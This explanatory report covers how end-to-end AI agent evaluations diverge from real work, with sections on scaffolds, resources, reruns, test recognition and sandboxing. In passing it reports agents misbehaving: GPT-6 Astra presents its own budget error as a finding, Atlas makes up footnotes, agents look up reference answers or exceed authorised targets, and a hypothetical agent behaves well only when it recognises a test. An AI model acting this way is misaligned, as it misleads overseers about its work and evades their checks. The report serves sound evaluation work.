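Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover 86 agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions), user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built a benchmark, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

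The teams without benchmarks had practical reasons for not building them. Regulated industries have little public data, and collecting and labelling private records for a test set could take months. One company's agents used different tools and local dialogue for each client, so no standard test would have suited them all. Coding was the exception, because a team can compile the program and run its tests within minutes.

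In the survey, where respondents could choose several methods, 74% said people check the agent's results, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so sampling error alone gives the 74% a range of about 57% to 86%. Many respondents also came through the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise treating the study as evidence of how practitioners work, not as a set of fixed percentages.

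Companies also narrow the agent's job. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in. One team's agent investigates faults in live software but can only write reports for engineers to review. An agent limited to such narrow work may succeed more often than its benchmark score suggests, even though it could not do the whole job. Only 39% of the survey's respondents had compared their agent with the software or people it might replace, so many of the others could not have known whether it was an improvement.

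In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% that needed more than a month. Only 13% found the change almost effortless.

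These figures cover engineering in general, so they don't show how much time went on testing. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that the delay arises partly because teams fit their prompts, scaffolds and evaluations to one model's behaviour, and a newer model can break them. Some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement. Slow ground truth makes this worse, because if errors take three months to surface and a better model appears every few months, a company will often be judging a model it is about to replace.

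### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Companies usually keep such results private, but Epoch AI published three rounds of tests of agents on its own work in 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first, a small round in February. The researcher Anson Ho took three tasks that people at Epoch had already done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it.

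All three attempts failed. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions differed widely from those of Epoch's own version. After about 40 comments over two rounds, an article written by Claude Opus 4.5 still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text of another article into Epoch's newsletter editor and then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and one click would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could have stopped it, but the risk is a good reason to run an agent without live permissions first.

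The October study was larger and more systematic. Mantell and Stewart report that six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and was given about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task, with no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

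*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. Meeting 65% of the requirements also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the agents may have met the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

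GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up would have got a false result.

Another task was to make a graphic in Epoch's style, given many examples. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into its chart that the main point was hard to see, while an Epoch designer made a simple chart. In general, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

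In the November round, Hong tested six models, including the new GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra again averaged 65%, but Fable reached 82%. Still no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so asking them to check their work would not have fixed the problem.

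Epoch's tests resemble a real job more than most benchmarks do, but they cover one small organisation whose staff both set the standard and judged the results. They also include only 11 tasks. If these were a random sample of Epoch's work, zero successes would still be compatible with a true completion rate of up to 24%.

The tasks weren't a random sample, partly because Epoch had removed one that a model could do. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to show what agents still can't do, but it pushes the number of completed tasks towards zero.

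Removing tasks also distorts how the average changes over time. Suppose a model scores 80% on two of ten tasks and 55% on the other eight, for an average of 60%. Its successor scores 100% on the two and 60% on the eight, which raises the average to 68%. If the evaluator then removes the two tasks with perfect scores, the successor's average drops to 60%, and a chart of the averages shows no progress even though the successor did better on every task. The evaluator can avoid this by continuing to run the old tasks and also publishing the average for the original set.

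### Tax files and freelance jobs

Several benchmarks from outside Epoch also start from real work, but some keep more of its mess than others. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), released in October, tests agents on tax work in 50 environments containing 1,789 files. Surge AI sells evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it benefits commercially from a test that shows where models are weak.

The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123, including draft returns, payroll records, emails and photographs. In one, the client assumes that a silo-services company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews shows work in five states, which affects the taxes it owes. The agent has to notice the conflict without being told about it. In another, a woman named Anna asks whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Both dates qualify for an exemption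 on up to $250,000 of gains, but she would lose it if the sale slipped beyond August 2027. Opus mentioned the deadline in all five attempts and Astra in none.

A run passes only if it meets at least 95% of the assignment's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its runs, the highest rate of any model, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at all 50 assignments, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and the differences are far too small to rank the three models.

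Tax experts based the assignments on real workflows but wrote the supporting records themselves, and other experts checked that every assignment was solvable. The files therefore contain only contradictions that an expert thought to include. This gives the evaluator a reliable ground truth, which actual client papers might not, but it does not show how often such contradictions occur in a tax office.

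UpBench's jobs, in contrast, came from paying clients. Yi and colleagues kept only jobs with a fixed price, a single milestone, clear requirements and a confirmed payment, so the set focuses on simple projects. They left out hourly work because its scope is harder to define. Freelancers also labelled whether each job post gave enough information to do the work. An agent that does well on these 322 jobs might do much worse across the whole marketplace.

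Freelancers, rather than the clients, wrote the rubrics that serve as ground truth. They worked from the job posts and attachments, without seeing the original deliverables or the messages between client and freelancer. If a client changed their mind halfway through, the rubric still reflects the original request. Other freelancers then mark each requirement as a pass or fail and explain why in writing. That feedback is useful to developers and makes it possible to test how much an agent improves when an expert tells it what is wrong.

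Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten software tasks from private code that the company licensed. The solutions aren't online, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest success rate in September, at 38.8%. The 640 runs average eight attempts per task for each of the eight set-ups, but with only ten tasks the margin of error could be as large as 30 points.

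### Real people in place of simulated customers

Replay, like many benchmarks, needs a stand-in, usually a language model, to answer when the agent asks a question that nobody answered at the time. To test how well language models fill this role, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent and the grader stayed the same, so only the customer changed. Three separate groups of people worked through all the tasks, and the researchers compared them with 31 simulators.

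The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave most of their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure of what they wanted. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above those they achieve with people.

To measure the effect on outcomes, they sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

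average gap = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group × difference between the success rates with simulated and real customers)

where each difference counts as positive whichever rate is higher. Among the 16 simulators in the paper's main table, the gap ranged from 9.6 points for GPT-4o to 22 points for HumanLike-7B, a model that its developers had trained to converse like a person. GPT-5.1's gap was 17.2 points. But two groups of people also differed from each other by 8.1 points on this measure, so the best simulators were only slightly further from people than people were from one another.

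The simulators were worse at judging the service. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. τ-bench's pass-or-fail grade was only weakly related to how people rated the conversation. A company that wants to know whether customers would use its agent again therefore needs to ask them.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved success rates by up to 9 points. The simulators were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

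The two studies can both be right, because the effect of simulating customers on an overall score depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of moderate tasks with simulated customers and 70% with people, but 20% of hard tasks with simulated customers and 30% with people. In a test with equal numbers of each, both overall rates are 50%, so the simulator appears perfect. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the gap separately at each level of difficulty.

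Neither study used customers with real problems. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, paid volunteers followed a written role and had no money at stake. A customer whose flight has been cancelled may be angrier, vaguer or more persistent than a volunteer playing one, so the full gap could be larger.

### How large the gap is

In February, Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.2 had matched industry professionals on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained modest. It attributed this gap to benchmarks' need for clean, closed tasks that evaluators can run quickly and often. The October results support this explanation, since a person must still find and fix every fault left by an agent that meets 65% of the requirements.

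But slow economic change is weak evidence about how well agents work. A company may need weeks to put a capable model into an existing system, as Marshall's survey found, and many companies restrict what their agents can do. So adoption would lag behind benchmark scores even if the scores perfectly predicted performance at work.

Subtracting one published score from another doesn't measure the gap either, because the scoring rules differ too much. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one independently 82% of the time. With partial credit, it scores 82%, the same as Fable 5.2 in Epoch's November test. Under DAYJOB's rule, it could miss at most one of the 20 and would pass about 10% of the time, close to the top score on that benchmark. The two scores could therefore describe equally good work.

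The kind of work affects results just as much. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. Scores also become outdated quickly. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models and better scaffolds raised results on the Remote Labor Index within months.

A fair estimate would compare the same agent on a benchmark and on live work of the same kind, with the same standard and the same amount of human help. None of these studies does all of that. The experiments with simulated customers come closest because they change only one condition, but their gaps vary in size and direction with the simulator and the difficulty of the task.

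A company can still measure the gap for its own agent. Suppose the invoice agent completes 85% of clean test tasks, 78% of a random sample of past invoices in a replay, and 70% of a random share of new invoices in a live trial, all graded to the same standard. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the seven-point drop from the test to the replay reflects differences between the test tasks and real invoices. The eight-point drop from the replay to the live trial comes from conditions the replay did not reproduce, such as suppliers who answer late, or from changes in the invoices since last year. Parallel running on the new invoices would help separate these causes, since the agent would see the current invoices but get no replies.

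## What moves the score besides the model

A company can attribute those drops to real working conditions only if nothing else changed between its three tests. An end-to-end score depends on the model, scaffold, budget and environment, and changing any of the last three can affect it more than changing the model. On the games benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the same scaffold. Putting GPT-6.2 Astra in a different scaffold added about 30 points.

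### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no stated rules or goals. The agent must work out both by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, now reports results from two scaffolds, which it calls "harnesses". In the standard one, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses memory features designed by the model's provider.

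The first row below comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the second from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other two from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported | Standard scaffold | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
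| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI traced the low score for GPT-5.6 Sol to memory. After every move, the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score nearly tripled and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

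OpenAI sells the software interface it recommends to evaluators, so it benefits from this argument. But ARC Prize later found an even larger gap in points in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard scaffold as the fair way to compare models from different companies.

The score in the second column is more relevant to a company that would run Astra in OpenAI's own software. A researcher comparing models needs common conditions, but a common scaffold can still suit one model better than another. For example, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and the standard scaffold removes that reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that scaffold with 81.2%, according to Faisal, and some of its 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may come from the scaffold suiting it better.

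Evaluators can check whether a scaffold favours some models by testing several models in several scaffolds. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* did this with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web's live websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Testing every model in just one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

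The pairing of model and scaffold also affects the price. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 for the set of tasks and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two points. On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run was as accurate as the most expensive run, or more accurate.

Scaffolds written for one kind of task usually score higher than a general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, although the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24. A company that plans to use one general agent for everything should therefore expect worse performance than specialised scaffolds achieve.

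The scaffold's instructions can also contradict the benchmark's. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. The scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then wrote an explanation of why they couldn't answer, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

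A heavily engineered scaffold can help a much smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can still read after its working memory fills up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. This doesn't show that it plays better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because the test conditions were different. Frieder also used a retrained version of the model in one of the selected entries and credits the result to many choices together, so the score doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. The Remote Labor Index has the same problem, because newer models also had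 a second agent criticising their work.

### More reasoning and more time

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared a higher and a lower setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. Those 21 include ties, although the paper's abstract describes reasoning as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". About half the comparisons would come out lower by chance if the setting made no difference, so the result is better evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help than that it lowered accuracy. The models date from 2025, and the high setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

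The scaffold can determine whether reasoning improves the score. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at every reasoning setting, including none. In the standard scaffold, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, with 35.2% for no reasoning. The maximum setting was also the cheapest there, at $26,098 compared with $49,791 for no reasoning, probably because an agent that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

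Speed affects the score when a test has a time limit. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably cut off many of Sol's runs and make the seven-point gap look much larger.

### How the machine changes the result

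A coding agent installs software, runs programs and tests its own work, so it needs memory and processor time as well as a model. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of the machine's resources. Under the strictest limits, the system shut a container down if it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory even for a moment. Tripling the allowance cut the infrastructure error rate to 2.1%, but the change in score was small enough to be due to chance, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

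Beyond that point, the extra memory made the tasks easier. Removing the limits reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would leave more than two points of the gain unexplained. Anthropic found that agents with plenty of memory could use approaches that fail without it. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch with basic tools and finish within the limit, so the memory allowance affects which model appears better.

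The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each.

An infrastructure failure can cause correct work to be scored as a failure. Suppose the invoice agent files the duplicate and sends the right email, but the container runs out of memory before the harness can copy the ledger for grading. The harness records a failure because it has nothing to grade. If the container dies halfway through the job, the agent never finishes, but the recorded failure still reflects the machine more than the agent. The harness should log why each run ended. In three benchmarks on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents met a crashed browser, a missing file or some other obstacle in the set-up in about 40% of failed tasks. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so 40% is an upper limit on the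 share the obstacles caused.

Infrastructure can also change how many tasks a score covers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system shuts it down. The evaluator should set the two so that scores at either level differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead below 3 points until both agents have run under matching conditions. This margin is in addition to the variation between identical runs.

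### Repeating a test months later

An evaluator who repeats a test in six months may be testing a different system under the same name. Websites change their layouts, as happened with OSWorld's Chrome tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Resellers can also serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Several scaffolds stopped working with o3 and o4-mini after an update to OpenAI's interface removed a setting they relied on.

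Even the time of day may affect the score. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates rose and fell over the day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy. They haven't measured the effect, but they suggest running a test at several times and on several days.

Frozen copies of websites, databases and software packages prevent changes in the originals from affecting an agent's score. But a copied website gradually becomes less like the current web, so a high score on it may not carry over to live sites.

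Evaluators can record dated versions of software they can't freeze. Providers often offer a model under a name that includes its release date, which is safer to test than a name that always points to the latest release. The scaffold, tasks and grader need version numbers too. Tracking versions is difficult with commercial products. Epoch AI points out that measuring the best available performance means using products such as Claude Code, which makes results somewhat harder to reproduce.

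Scheduled reruns of the same agent show whether something besides the agent has changed. Suppose an agent scores 70% in January and 64% on the same tasks in June, while a new agent scores 72% in June. The new agent is only two points above the old agent's January score, but eight points above its June score. The June comparison is the fair one if the changes affected both agents equally.

An open-weight model stored on the evaluator's own computer is especially useful for these reruns, because nobody else can alter it. If its score drops by more than chance would explain, the tasks or the tools have changed. If its score holds steady while a hosted model's score drops, the provider's service probably caused the drop.

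### When the agent recognises a test

A test predicts an agent's behaviour at work only if the agent behaves the same way during the test. Some agents, like the web agents that Kirgis and colleagues described in 2026, recognise that they are being tested and act on it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the reference answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper.

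An agent's ability to recognise a test is a more serious problem when the test measures whether it respects its limits. OpenAI tested what its models do when a task is very hard or impossible, without the safeguards used in its products. According to the GPT-6 Astra launch page, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. Astra may have learned to respect the limits, or it may have recognised the test, and the percentages alone don't show which.

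Suppose the invoice agent pays suppliers without approval in 10% of the cases it takes to be real, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the test runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of 4%. If it recognises all of them, the rate will be 0%, the same as for an agent that always asks for approval. More runs wouldn't help. Finding no unapproved payments in 300 runs means that the rate at work is probably below about 1%, but only if the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work.

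An evaluator can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. It is better to remove clues, such as a benchmark's name in a file path or a supplier called Example Ltd, and to build tasks from real past cases. The company can then compare the test with a sample of live work. If the agent asks for approval on nearly every payment in the test but on only half of similar live payments, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in live work.

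### Keeping test runs away from real systems

An agent in an end-to-end test takes actions that can reach beyond the test, whereas a wrong answer in a response-level test is only text. During 2026, misconfigured environments let agents under test reach real outside systems.

Evaluators therefore need to isolate a test with technical barriers rather than rely on telling the agent that everything is simulated. The network should block every connection except those on a short list. The environment should contain no working passwords, access keys or payment cards. For the invoice agent, the mail server should store email without delivering it, and payments should go to a simulated bank. Before the first run, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, since a setting that looks right may not work. The harness should also stop any run that attempts a forbidden connection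 and alert a person.

Limiting what an agent can look up can also change its score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models, restricted internet access and sealed the project histories in SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. In the open version, Opus had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. Its score would have fallen to about 32% if it couldn't solve any of those problems itself, so it could evidently solve many of them. Some of the drop may also come from blocking documentation that programmers normally consult.

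### What a report of results should state

Two end-to-end scores are comparable only if their reports give enough detail for a reader to see what differed:

- the dated version of the model and its reasoning setting
- the scaffold and its version, including what it keeps in memory and any second agent that checks the work
- the limits on time, money and attempts, along with the actual cost
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processor power, and the number of runs that crashed
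- the versions of the tasks and grader, the dates of the runs, and whether the websites were live or frozen
- what the agent could reach on the internet, and any signs in the transcripts that it recognised the test
- the number of tasks planned and scored, the runs per task and the margin of error
- whether the score gives partial credit, and how much help people gave
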